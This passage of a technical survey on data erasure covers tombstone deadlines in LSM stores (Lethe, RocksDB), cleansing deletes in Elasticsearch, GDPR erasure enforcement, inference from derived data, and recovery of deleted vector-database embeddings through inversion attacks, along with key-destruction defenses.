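*Enabling Timely and Persistent Deletion in LSM-Engines* (Sarkar, Papon and colleagues, 2023) presented an extended version, Lethe+, and compared it with RocksDB. In the deadline tests, the two systems differed only in when they started a merge and which file they picked. The researchers wrote 1 GB of data in 1 KB entries, and 2% to 10% of the writes were deletes. They set the deadline to a sixth, a quarter or half of the running time, to represent two, three or six months in a year of operation.

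With the deadline at half the running time, RocksDB finished with about 40,000 overdue tombstones, some 40% of all those inserted. Lethe+ had none.

The paper's summary gives these results relative to RocksDB:

| Measure | Lethe+ |
|---|---|
| Read throughput | 1.17 to 1.4 times higher |
| Space amplification (outdated data relative to live data) | 2.1 to 9.8 times lower |
| Write amplification (rewriting of data already on disk) | 4 to 25% higher |

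Reads are faster partly because deleted keys no longer take up space in the Bloom filters, which reduces unnecessary disk reads. But the detailed results give the lookup gain as "up to 17%", the bottom of the range in the summary, so 1.17 times is probably the safer figure.

In a run with a 60-second deadline, Lethe+ had written 40% more data than RocksDB after three minutes, but only 0.7% more after about 15. When dead entries are removed early, later merges don't have to copy them.

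An earlier comparison of ten compaction strategies suggests a larger overhead. In *Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space (Updated Version)*, Sarkar, Staratzis and colleagues (2021) found that merging by tombstone age moved more data than a strategy designed to reduce writes, by 18% with the deadline at half the running time and by 35% with the deadline at a third.

All these tests used artificial workloads, and the Lethe+ runs lasted minutes, with the write-ahead log turned off. The tests are good evidence that the method meets its deadlines at that scale. The overhead of a 30-day deadline on several terabytes is much less certain.

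### Deleting by date

Clinics also have to delete records that have reached a certain age. If the table is sorted by patient number, visits from ten years ago are scattered through every file, and an ordinary LSM store has to rewrite the whole tree to remove them.

Lethe therefore has a second component, called KiWi, that changes the order of data within a file. KiWi groups neighboring disk pages into tiles. The tiles are sorted by patient number, but the pages within each tile are sorted by date. To delete everything before 2016, the engine can drop whole pages without reading them and rewrite only the few that contain both old and newer visits.

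Lookups become slower, because a patient's record could be on any page of a tile. KiWi+, the version in Lethe+, uses smaller tiles in the upper levels to reduce this slowdown. In a test that deleted 10% of the entries, the deletion took about 60% less work with KiWi+ than with an ordinary layout. Its overall effect depends on how often people read the data. With 10 million lookups in the workload, KiWi+ saved only about 1% of disk operations.

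### Scheduled compaction and RocksDB's timers

Companies usually enforce a deletion deadline by compacting the whole database every 7, 30 or 60 days, depending on their agreements with customers. This works in any LSM store, but it might mean rewriting 200 GB to erase one row, and it slows down queries while it runs. An engineer on X-Engine, Alibaba's storage engine, told Sarkar and colleagues that forcing compactions to meet a deletion deadline "quickly introduces performance pains". A tombstone that just misses one compaction has to wait for the next, so the interval has to be shorter than the deadline.

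RocksDB has a timer called `ttl`, officially described in RocksDB's *Deprecate option `periodic_compaction_seconds` for FIFO compaction*, which defaults to 30 days for leveled compaction. When all the keys in a file above the bottom level are older than the limit, RocksDB merges the file downward, usually one level at a time until it reaches the bottom.

Sarkar and colleagues accept that this can enforce a deadline, but say it can take as much work as compacting the whole tree. FADE moves a file down the tree in stages, each with its own time limit, while `ttl` leaves the file alone for 30 days and then moves it all the way down. RocksDB has since narrowed the gap. In *Try to start TTL earlier with kMinOverlappingRatio is used*, the developer sdong gave priority to files past half their limit, so that fewer are left when it expires.

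The default setting doesn't guarantee erasure within 30 days. According to the official description, one recent key in the same file is enough to delay the merge. When the developers introduced the timer, they also scheduled these merges to run only when there was no other background work.

The `periodic_compaction_seconds` option is easy to confuse with `ttl`. It rewrites old files in the same level, according to RocksDB's *Clarify usage for options `ttl` and `periodic_compaction_seconds` for universal compaction*, so it wouldn't bring Keller's tombstone any closer to a row in a lower level. Haneesha (2025), in *Avoiding periodic compaction on bottommost level*, asked about using it to limit how long tombstones in the higher levels take up space. From the descriptions, `ttl` seems better for that.

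Short time limits for clearing tombstones can be disruptive. In RocksDB's *Feature request*, a user who had set the timers to clear them every few hours asked for a way to slow down the resulting compactions.

RocksDB can also compact a file early when it has many tombstones close together or when tombstones make up a large share of the file. This helps after a bulk delete, but a single tombstone like Keller's, in a file full of live records, wouldn't trigger early compaction.

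### Faster reads without earlier erasure

Tombstones slow down queries that read many keys in order. If the clinic deletes 10,000 patients with consecutive numbers, anyone who lists the patients has to wait while the engine steps over 10,000 tombstones. RocksDB introduced a remedy in June 2026, available from version 11.3.0 and off by default.

When a query passes a long run of tombstones with no live key between them, RocksDB now writes a range tombstone, a single entry that covers the whole run, so later queries can skip it in one step. RocksDB does this during queries rather than compactions because a query checks every level. A compaction reads only the files it is merging, so it might find tombstones for keys 10, 20 and 30 but miss a live key 15 in another level. A range tombstone written then would delete key 15.

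RocksDB's developers tested this on a million keys, with runs of 100 deletes scattered among them. Forward scans went from 2,685 to 266,733 operations a second, about 99 times faster, and reverse scans became about 368 times faster. The developers had switched off automatic compaction, so the speedup didn't come from erasing anything; the old tombstones stayed on disk, and the database gained a few entries.

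*Lethe* and the range-tombstone feature both make reads faster, but only Lethe does so by removing the data. *Don't Forget Range Delete!* (2025) also aims to speed up lookups, using a separate index of deleted ranges. An operator who judges deletion by query speed could easily conclude that the deleted data is gone. Faster queries may also delay erasure, since people often run a compaction because queries are slow.

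### What the deadline leaves out

The survey *Rethinking LSM-tree based Key-Value Stores* (2025) presents Lethe as a response to the privacy problem that people can still recover deleted data from storage. But Lethe's deadline applies only to one LSM-tree on one machine.

When several machines hold copies of the same data, erasing faster can make zombies more likely. Suppose the clinic's three nodes all ran Lethe with a five-day deadline. Nodes 1 and 2 would drop Keller's tombstone by 6 September, and node 3, offline since August, would return on the 13th still holding her row. Cassandra's grace period exists to prevent this. A replicated store could apply Lethe's deadline to the data but keep the tombstone in the last level until every node has received it.

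Open snapshots can also delay erasure. A RocksDB snapshot is a fixed view of the database at one moment, which lets a backup job or a long query read data that doesn't change. RocksDB has to keep any deleted record that an open snapshot includes, however often it compacts. Lethe uses RocksDB's storage, so it would presumably have to wait for the snapshot to close too, and the clinic would need to limit how long a snapshot can stay open.

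Finished backups are outside the tree altogether, and no merge changes them.

The deadline also does not cover the disk itself. Sarkar and colleagues count a delete as persistent once the tree contains no older entry for the key, so Keller's diagnosis can still be on the disk on 2 October, in freed space that has not been overwritten yet.

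## Elasticsearch: erasing every copy in a system

A company usually has copies of the same data in places Lethe's deadline doesn't cover. For example, the clinic may have put Keller's visit note into Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, so doctors can search old notes by keyword. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) tried to give Elasticsearch a delete operation that removes every copy of the deleted data.

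A deletion is timed if it happens at a known time, either immediately or after a set period. It is thorough if it covers every copy in the system. A "cleansing" delete is both. Even a thorough delete doesn't guarantee physical erasure, because it only sends a delete request to each part of the system that may hold the data, without requiring the disk to be overwritten.

Elasticsearch's ordinary delete does not fully erase a document, and since version 5 it cannot be set to run automatically after a given time.

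### Where one note ends up

Elasticsearch uses a search library called Lucene, which stores documents in segments. Like SSTables, segments are files that the software writes once and later merges. The main structure in a segment is the inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 notes in one segment, and only two, Keller's and another patient's, contain the word "sarcoidosis" (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs).

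When the clinic deletes Keller's note, Lucene sets one bit to mark it as deleted, and searches skip it. The entry for "sarcoidosis" still points to her note, and her text stays in the segment until a merge. If nobody else's note contained the word, it would remain in the index as a "ghost term". According to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, ghost terms can still affect searches that allow for misspellings.

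The deleted note also affects how Elasticsearch ranks the other one. Rare words count for more in a search, and the default formula for a word's weight is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of notes and n is the number that contain the word. Until the merge, Lucene still counts Keller's note, so N = 1,000, n = 2 and the weight is 5.99. After the merge, N = 999, n = 1 and the weight is 6.50, as it would be if her note had never been there. The difference is a small residual influence, and it can be visible from outside. Elastic's *Getting consistent scoring* explains that two copies of an index can give the same document different scores if only one copy has merged away its deleted documents.

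Segments also contain trees for searching numbers and dates, and columns of values for sorting. Sun and colleagues list the other places where Elasticsearch keeps data:

| Place | What it can contain | How long it stays after an ordinary delete |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | The note's words, values and text | Until a merge rewrites the segment |
| Caches | Parts of files and results of earlier searches | Depends on how busy the system is |
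| Transaction log | Changes not yet committed to the index | Until Elasticsearch flushes the log |
| Event logs | Document text, in the log of slow operations or when detailed tracing is on | No limit |
| Snapshots | A full backup | No limit |
| Replicas | Their own segments, caches and logs | Same as on the main copy |

Elasticsearch has a command to delete a chosen document only from the segments, and even there it doesn't guarantee when the data will go.

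### What a forced merge misses

An operator who doesn't want to wait can force a merge. By default, Elasticsearch then flushes the transaction log. But a forced merge doesn't edit old snapshots or event logs, and removing one item from a cache requires clearing the whole cache.

It may not even remove the note from its segment. With the option for removing deleted documents, Elasticsearch rewrites only segments in which more than 10% of the documents are deleted, according to Elastic's *Force merge API*. A segment of a million notes would need more than 100,000 deletions, so the command would leave Keller's note in place. This happened to the user who started the forum thread *_forcemerge not doing anything*. Elasticsearch reported success on all three parts of the index but purged nothing.

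The operator can lower the threshold or merge everything into one segment, which can temporarily double the disk space used. Elastic advises against forced merges on an index that is still receiving writes, because they can produce segments larger than 5 GB. Ordinary merges skip these segments, so documents deleted later accumulate in them.

Replicas can delay erasure further. Elasticsearch keeps some recently deleted documents through merges so that it can replay changes to a replica that missed them. If a replica goes offline at 09:00, and the clinic adds a note at 09:10 and deletes it at 09:30, a forced merge at 10:00 may still keep the note. This protection lasts 12 hours by default, according to Elastic's *History retention settings*. A replica that returns after that has to copy the whole index again, so it can't bring back a deleted record as node 3 did in Cassandra.

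### The cleansing delete and its cost

Sun and colleagues left Elasticsearch's own code alone and wrote about 450 lines of Python that run from outside. After the ordinary delete, their script does five things:

1. It forces a merge, with the option for removing deleted documents.
2. It clears Elasticsearch's caches and the operating system's.
3. It flushes the transaction log.
4. It restores the snapshot on another server, deletes the document there, flushes and merges the index, and makes a new snapshot to replace the old one.
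5. It goes through the event logs and cuts out the data.

They tested the script on 36 million posts (33 GB) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They deleted either one post or 1,000 while a standard benchmark ran six kinds of search.

| Step | Time | Effect on searches |
|---|---|---|
| Merge and flush | Under a millisecond | None |
| Clearing the caches | About 10 milliseconds | Throughput fell to 50–60% of normal and recovered in 6 to 8 seconds |
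| Editing the event logs | Under a second | None reported |
| Restoring and remaking the snapshot | About 12 minutes each | None reported |

The whole operation took about 24 minutes, and the snapshot took up nearly all of that time. The researchers conclude that the overhead is small enough to build cleansing deletes into Elasticsearch, especially if companies run them in nightly or weekly batches.

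The merge time is suspiciously short. Elasticsearch can't rewrite a large segment in under a millisecond, and when the researchers deleted half of the posts, the merge took 23 minutes. In the small tests, probably no segment reached the 10% threshold, so Elasticsearch rewrote nothing and the deleted posts stayed in the index. The paper reports timings but no check that the text had left the files. The new snapshot may have the same problem, since it copies an index that went through a similar merge.

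With the threshold set to zero, the script should do what the researchers intended. But removing one post could then require rewriting a segment of several gigabytes, and their measurements don't show how much that would slow searches. The snapshot step also has to be repeated for every backup, so a clinic that keeps 30 daily snapshots of this size would need about 12 hours.

### Google Cloud's 180 days

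Sun and colleagues cite Google Cloud's promise to delete all copies within 180 days as a precedent for cleansing deletes. Under the current contract, the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google must still delete the data "as soon as reasonably practicable and within a maximum period of 180 days", unless the law requires it to keep the data.

The 180 days start when a customer deletes data and can no longer recover it. If the customer leaves Google Cloud, a recovery period of up to 30 days comes first, so the total can apparently reach 210 days.

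Google Cloud describes the stages in a document last updated in May 2024. Google aims to mark the data as deleted within 24 hours. Removing it from active systems generally takes about two months, enough for two major rounds of garbage collection, which reclaims the space. Backups can take the full six months. Google waits for them to expire and then overwrites them, whereas Sun's script edits them. Google may also destroy the encryption key before the backups expire.

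This is a much longer wait than 24 minutes, but it is a contractual limit that includes backups. It doesn't solve the clinic's problem with Elasticsearch, though. If the clinic runs Elasticsearch on a rented Google server and deletes Keller's note, her text is still in a segment file that the clinic is using. Nobody has deleted that file, so Google's 180 days haven't started.

### What regulators have penalized

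Sun and colleagues also examined how European regulators enforce the right to erasure. In a collection of 4,206 decisions from the first five years of the GDPR, up to May 2023, they found 205 that cited Article 17. About 55% of these were warnings or criticisms without a fine. The paper calls all 205 violations, which slightly overstates the number, because in one of them the Hungarian regulator told a law firm that only individuals, not organizations, have this right.

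Most of the decisions had little to do with storage. In 54 cases the company never replied to the request, in 25 it replied late, and in 78 it misapplied the legal exemptions. Only 15 cases concerned systems that didn't support deletion properly, five concerned a failure to pass the deletion on to other systems, and three concerned database constraints. In another 17, the company said it had deleted the data but had done nothing.

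The researchers point out that regulators can catch an unanswered request more easily than a failure inside a storage system. A patient knows whether the clinic replied, but can't look inside its Lucene segments, so the count is poor evidence of how often deleted data stays on disk.

The researchers also tested whether companies could learn from these decisions. All 40 erasure decisions from the sixth year fitted the categories from the first five, and 32 closely matched an earlier case. The researchers conclude that companies could have avoided those 32 by studying the earlier decisions, although the matches were the researchers' own judgment.

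A more recent review found similar problems. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), 32 authorities questioned 764 organizations about erasure in 2025, and nine authorities opened formal investigations. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, lists misuse of the exceptions and difficulty setting retention periods among the main issues (EDPB (2026)).

From the first five years of decisions, Sun and colleagues identified six "anti-patterns", common practices that make erasure harder:

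| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Using personal data as database keys | The French retailer Carrefour struggled to delete email addresses because of its database's key constraints |
| Anonymizing data instead of deleting it | A Danish taxi company anonymized 9 million ride records but kept enough other data to reconstruct them |
| Not labeling data with the person it belongs to | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, asked people for photographs so that it could find their pictures |
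| Deleting too little or too much | The French retailer Brico Privé only deactivated accounts; Google also told websites about requests to remove links to them |
| Logging without limits | A Belgian organization kept too much information about the erasure requests themselves |
| Demanding too much proof of identity | Groupon and Twitter asked for national ID, which people hadn't needed to open an account |

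Brico Privé's practice was a plain case of logical deletion, and the French regulator fined it €500,000.

### Recomputing a deleted value

Deleting every copy of Keller's record might still leave figures calculated from it. For example, the clinic might have seen three patients on 3 March and stored their bills along with the day's total.

| Entry | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
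| Patient A | €120 | €120 |
| Patient B | €85 | €85 |
| Keller | €340 | (empty) |
| Total for the day | €545 | €545 |

Anyone who can read the table can work out the missing amount: 545 − 120 − 85 = 340. If only one procedure on the clinic's price list costs €340, they also know which procedure she had.

Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, propose that in such cases, nobody should be able to infer more about a deleted value from the database than they could have just before it was entered. Before the clinic entered Keller's bill, the total was €205 and revealed nothing about her, so to meet this standard the clinic has to correct the total or delete it.

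The order in which people enter data matters under this standard. In the paper's example, a database has a rule that anyone who lives in Irvine, California, has the area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code first and her city second. If she later deletes the area code, the city still narrows it down to two possibilities. That inference wasn't possible when she entered the area code, so the database has to delete the city as well. If she had entered the city first, it could stay.

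In the first case, this is stricter than comparing with the never-inserted reference. If Alice had never entered her area code, her city would still be stored and would still narrow the area code down to two possibilities, so a company using that reference could keep the city.

To apply the standard, the company needs a list of rules stating which values depend on which others. The researchers' software tracks what has changed since each value was entered and looks for the smallest set of further deletions that would block the new inferences. In tests on five datasets, it needed few extra deletions on average. But it uses only the listed rules, so a deleted value could still be inferred through a dependency that nobody listed.

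Totals and other derived figures follow a separate schedule because the software can recompute them instead of permanently deleting them. In the paper's example of a social network, the site recalculates each user's total likes at least every seven days. Garg and colleagues' stricter definition leads to a related requirement that a company track how it uses each person's data, because otherwise it can't know what else to delete.

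### When the deletion itself gives information away

Correcting the total isn't always enough. Someone who saw €545 yesterday and sees €205 today can subtract to recover Keller's bill. If the clinic deletes ten patients' bills before it updates the total, the same subtraction gives only the sum of the ten bills.

In their 2026 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore distinguish between inferences from the remaining data and inferences from the pattern of deletions. They return to the employee who wants a salary band deleted. Suppose team and job title predict salary only for band B3 and above, and the company also blanks those two fields to prevent a guess. The extra blanks then suggest that the salary was in B3 or higher.

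They propose limiting how much the database can change an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Keller had a particular procedure. If what remains after the deletion raises that estimate to 12%, the clinic might accept it, but a rise to 95% would mean the deletion had failed. The limit applies to the change in belief because the observer may already know a lot from other sources.

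A company can enforce such a limit only for the dependencies it knows about, so the paper splits the total leakage into two parts:

total leakage ≤ leakage through known dependencies + leakage through unknown ones

The company can control the first part, but can only estimate the second or report it as a risk. The total can also grow after the deletion, because new records can make an old value easier to guess. The paper is mostly a research agenda, and its survey found no existing system that controls both the remaining data and the pattern of deletions.

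### Is a trained model just derived data?

The 2026 paper counts learned models as derived data, along with summaries and caches. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because the daily total and the clinic's language model are both calculated from many people's records, and deleting Keller's record changes neither of them. The surest remedy for both is to repeat the calculation without her record.

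The clinic can correct the total instantly by subtracting €340, but it has no equivalent way to remove her note's effect from the model's weights.

Dependency rules also work badly for models. A rule can state that the total depends on three bills, but every weight in the model may depend slightly on every note. A yes-or-no rule would therefore require the clinic to discard or retrain the whole model after each request. Leaving out weak dependencies would avoid this, but it would also exempt a model that can output Keller's diagnosis. Chakraborty and colleagues see the same problem in databases, where many weak dependencies can add up to a serious leak, and they call for rules that give each dependency a strength. Measuring those strengths in a large model would be a hard research problem.

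A model comes closest to ordinary derived data when the clinic retrains it from scratch every month on the notes it still has. Keller's note then affects the model only until the next run, provided the clinic also deletes the old versions. If the clinic instead continues training the existing model on new notes, her note can still influence it, much as a deleted bill would still count if the clinic kept adding new bills to the old total of €545.

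## Vector databases: recovering deleted embeddings from disk

In the clinic's retrieval store, the embedding of Keller's visit note is a list of 768 numbers. These numbers can stay on disk after the clinic deletes the note, and someone may be able to reconstruct much of the note's text from them.

### Why the embedding stays on disk

An HNSW graph links each embedding to a few dozen similar ones and arranges them in layers. The top layer contains only a few embeddings, and the bottom layer contains all of them. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to the linked embedding closest to the query. When no linked embedding is closer, the search drops down a layer, and it collects its results at the bottom. In a large database, a search examines only a small fraction of the embeddings.

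Removing Keller's embedding would cut every route that runs through it. Her entry lists only outgoing links, so the database would have to search for the embeddings that link to hers and give each one a replacement link. It is much quicker to mark her embedding as deleted and leave it where it is.

hnswlib, the open-source library that ChromaDB uses, works this way. In Nomic AI's copy of the code, a search still passes through marked embeddings but leaves them out of the results. When the library saves the index to a file, it writes every entry, marked or not. With the default settings, Keller's entry takes up 3,212 bytes, and 3,072 of them are the embedding itself.

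The library can also overwrite a deleted record's numbers with those of a new record, as in Debian's *example_mt_replace_deleted.cpp*. But this option is off by default, and even with it on, Keller's embedding would stay until a new record happened to replace it.

### Turning an embedding back into text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced Vec2Text, the best-known method for reconstructing text from its embedding. The attacker needs the embedding and a way to run the same embedding model on other texts. Running the model is usually easy because most embedding models are public or available as a paid service.

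1. A language model called the inverter takes the embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop getting closer.

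*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) writes the difference between the target embedding e and the latest guess's embedding ê as e − ê. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. For embeddings of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the target was (0.6, 0.8). A guess with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 to the target. The target minus this embedding is (−0.4, 0.8), so the next guess needs a lower first number and a higher second one. The corrector has learned from millions of examples which changes of wording tend to have that effect. If its next guess has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.96.

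Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in the best case Morris and colleagues reported. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one sentence each, and counted how many it recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

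| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, many probably phrased alike ("What are the symptoms of..."), so the 47.4% doesn't apply to patient records. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined attacker could easily manage.

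### What came back from deleted records

In June 2026, Chakraborttii and colleagues tried Vec2Text on embeddings that a database was supposed to have deleted. They used the 500 deleted Wikipedia articles that were still in ChromaDB's index file, then several other sets of records. The embeddings came from GTR-base, and the researchers used a ready-made corrector without further training.

Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words, and the two texts have m and n words, then

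ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

A perfect copy scores 1. But a high score doesn't always mean a serious leak. Take the sentence "Maria Keller has sarcoidosis of the lungs" and two possible reconstructions:

| Reconstruction | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Kessler has cancer of the lungs | 5 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Keller sarcoidosis | 2 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

The first gets her surname and diagnosis wrong, while the second reveals both. Counting how often the corrector recovered a particular name or diagnosis is therefore more useful, and the researchers also did this for some of the records.

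| Deleted records | Number | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 | |
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
| Synthetic clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | 0.005 | |

The surname result is the most worrying for the clinic. To test whether the corrector was guessing common names, the researchers gave it 200 random lists of numbers. It wrote a person's name for 42% of them, but never the surname of a patient in the data. The attack was less successful with other details, recovering 3.4% of drug names and no birth dates or record numbers. It got the patient's gender right 73.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

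The biographies were also poorly reconstructed. On BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact wording, they scored 0.585, lower than the 0.606 scored by pairs of unrelated Wikipedia phrases. So the reconstructions probably got most of each biography wrong, even when they included the right name or place.

The attack failed almost completely on real hospital notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand. The corrector had been trained on Wikipedia-style text. After training on medical text, including some of the same kind of notes, it scored 0.077, and a more thorough search for the best wording raised this to 0.232. The higher score covers only "the retained records", probably about 20 notes, since the researchers had 100 and used 80 to train one version of the corrector.

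An attacker also seems to need a corrector trained for the model that produced the embeddings. When the researchers applied the GTR-base corrector to OpenAI embeddings, ROUGE-L was just 0.020. They conclude that the corrector doesn't have to match the model, but their test used other models only to compare finished reconstructions with the originals. Elaasar and Lopes did far better on OpenAI embeddings because they had trained a corrector for them.

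Photographs can be easier to identify. The researchers deleted the embeddings of some photos from a collection covering 158 people, then matched 99% of the deleted embeddings to the right person by comparing them with other photos of the same people that were still in the database. If all of someone's photos had been deleted, an attacker would need a picture of that person from somewhere else.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

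The researchers compare the 0.207 for Wikipedia with a score of zero, which they got by encrypting the embeddings and discarding the key. That comparison makes the attack look more successful than it was. When they instead added enough random noise to the embeddings to leave nothing of the originals, the reconstructions still scored 0.073, because the corrector writes fluent English whatever it receives and any two English texts share words like "the" and "of".

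The score of zero for encrypted embeddings is probably a technical accident. Encrypted bytes look random, and about one in 256 random 32-bit patterns is not a valid number, so around 95% of encrypted embeddings would contain at least one invalid value. The corrector may have produced nothing usable from them. Encryption destroyed the information, but a fairer baseline for an attack with no information is 0.073. The attack on Wikipedia articles scored 0.134 above that baseline.

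Many databases compress embeddings to save memory. In the reported tests, the attack kept 93% of its score after the mildest compression tested and 59% after the most severe. Counting only the part of the score above the lower baseline of 0.073 reduces these figures to about 90% and 37%.

ROUGE-L may understate what the attack recovered. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* trained its GTR-base version to produce 32 tokens, while the articles were up to 512 characters, or roughly 100 tokens. If the reconstructions stopped at 32 tokens, even one with every token correct would have scored only about 0.48 against a 100-token article.

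Noise is another possible defense, covered in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. Even the mildest noise that Chakraborttii and colleagues tried reduced the attack's score to 0.083, close to the baseline. But searches then found only 55.8% of the true ten nearest neighbors. The clinic would have to add the noise when it first stored Keller's note, so its searches would be less accurate for as long as the note was in use.

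### Had the databases finished deleting?

The researchers conclude that deleted embeddings persist in ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, but only the ChromaDB test shows this directly.

FAISS is a search library from Meta, and the type of index the researchers used, IndexHNSWFlat, has no delete function. When they tried to delete embeddings anyway, they got an error. They then read all 5,000 embeddings out of the index and counted 500 as deleted, though no deletion had taken place. This shows that a company can't rely on this index for deletion. The forum post *Removing items from k-NN index* cites the FAISS documentation for the same limitation, and its writer asks what happens when software built on FAISS accepts a delete request, which is a good question for any vendor whose product uses such an index.

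The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's file format, so they measured its disk usage before and after the deletion. Usage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB, which they interpret as a sign that the embeddings were still on disk. They may have been, but a database that writes deletion markers, as Cassandra does, will grow at first even if it later erases the deleted data.

Weaviate also calls its markers tombstones, and it runs a routine to clear them every 300 seconds by default, according to *Vector index*, a page of its current documentation. The same default was already in the code for version 1.26.4 (Weaviate's *hnsw*, 2024), and the researchers tested version 1.26.6. They don't report how long they waited before measuring, so they may have measured too early.

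Cleanup may also start later than five minutes after a deletion, because operators can set a minimum number of tombstones per cleanup. The documentation suggests a minimum of one million for a database with 300 million objects in each section, so Keller's tombstone might remain until 999,999 others had accumulated. Weaviate also keeps a log of changes to the graph and compacts it separately, so data could remain there after a cleanup.

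In the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, a customer complains of paying for vectors that their application has deleted but Weaviate has not yet reclaimed. In *RAM Not Freed After Deleting ~600K Objects*, akhilsharma asked why an old version was still using so much memory, and a reply recommended checking the `vector_index_tombstones` metric. The clinic could use the same metric to see whether any tombstones remain.

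Another approach is to rebuild the whole graph from the live records. The new graph won't contain Keller's embedding. Oracle's database rebuilds the graph automatically in the background once changes reach a certain percentage, so a single deletion might not trigger a rebuild for a long time.

Yet in the researchers' comparison of defenses, a full rebuild does no better than marking the records as deleted. Both score 0.207 because the researchers assume the attacker copied the index before the rebuild, and they concede that their own method wouldn't help in that case either. A rebuild works well against an attacker who gets the disk afterwards, except for any old bytes left in freed space.

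### Destroying a key instead of the data

Destroying an encryption key can make even old backups unreadable, if the clinic encrypted the data before backing it up. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a variation called epoch key rotation, in which each person has their own key. When Keller asks for deletion, the system encrypts her embeddings with her current key, discards that key, and creates a new one for anything she adds later. Encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and the attack recovered nothing from them afterwards. The system also signs a record of the deletion, although a signature can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the key.

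The encrypted embeddings stay in the graph as meaningless points and make searches less accurate. In the test, searches found 90.4% of the ten nearest neighbors, compared with 100% after an ordinary deletion.

The method encrypts embeddings only when someone asks for deletion, because they have to stay readable until then for graph comparisons. A backup from August therefore contains a readable copy of Keller's embedding, and destroying a key in September doesn't affect that copy. In practice, the method does about the same as overwriting her embedding with random bytes. It also works only if the new bytes replace the old ones on the disk. Solid-state drives usually write changes to a new location and clear the old one later, so the readable version can survive for a while.

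### SHIELD: a new key for every file

*SHIELD* (Thakkar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of RocksDB that encrypts its files from the start. The encryption is meant to protect data from intruders and untrusted storage providers, but it could also help with erasure. Every new file, including write-ahead logs, gets its own key. Since compaction writes new files, it also re-encrypts the data with new keys.

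Suppose the clinic keeps its patients table in this system:

| Event | Files in the table | Keys on the server |
|---|---|---|
| March: the clinic adds Keller's row | A: her row and other patients' | Key 1 |
| September: the clinic deletes it | A: as before. B: her tombstone | Keys 1 and 2 |
| Compaction merges A and B | C: the other patients' rows | Key 3 |

When SHIELD removes the old files, it also removes their keys from the server. File A's bytes may still be in freed disk space, which Lethe's deadline doesn't cover, but nobody can read them without key 1. The other patients' rows are safe because compaction has already copied them to file C under key 3. This avoids the problem with using a single key for the whole table.

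The clinic still has to wait for the right files to be merged, so it would need something like Lethe's deadline. It also has to choose between erasing old backups and keeping them usable. If it keeps key 1 to restore a backup of file A, Keller's row in that backup is still readable.

How much SHIELD slows RocksDB depends on the workload. In the worst case, a test of random writes on one machine, it was 36% slower than ordinary RocksDB. Collecting small writes in a buffer before encrypting them reduced the slowdown to 19%, though a crash can then lose whatever is in the buffer. Random reads were within 1% of normal speed. The design relies on compaction, so it wouldn't transfer easily to an HNSW index that the database updates in place.

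### Checking that the key is gone

Keys must also be deleted properly. SHIELD removes old keys from a protected cache on the server, but they come from a separate key service, which Thakkar and colleagues assume is secure. The service must not issue the same key twice, which helps against thieves, but it isn't required to destroy its own copy. A clinic that used SHIELD for erasure would have to make sure the service deleted its copies too.

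Chakraborttii and colleagues warn of the same problem with keys in SQLite, a small database that many programs use for internal storage. SQLite's ordinary delete command marks space as free without overwriting it, so a key the clinic has deleted can remain in these "free pages". Anyone who copies the disk could get both the encrypted embedding and its key. The researchers recommend storing keys in separate, protected hardware or overwriting them before deletion. Even then, an intruder with full control of the server could copy a key from memory while it is in use.

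ChromaDB normally stores document text in SQLite, so if deleting Keller's note leaves its text in a free page, anyone with the file could read it without inverting an embedding. The researchers didn't test this, but it would be much easier than reconstructing the note from 768 numbers. SQLite's `secure_delete` setting overwrites deleted content with zeros, but it doesn't affect backups.

The clinic can check for both kinds of leftovers by searching the raw database file for a phrase from Keller's note and by retrieving her embedding from hnswlib by its internal number, as the researchers did. Leftover copies of a key are harder to find because a key is just 32 random bytes. The clinic has to search for these copies before it discards the last known one, because afterwards it won't know which bytes to look for.

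## Vector databases: whether a deleted record still affects search results

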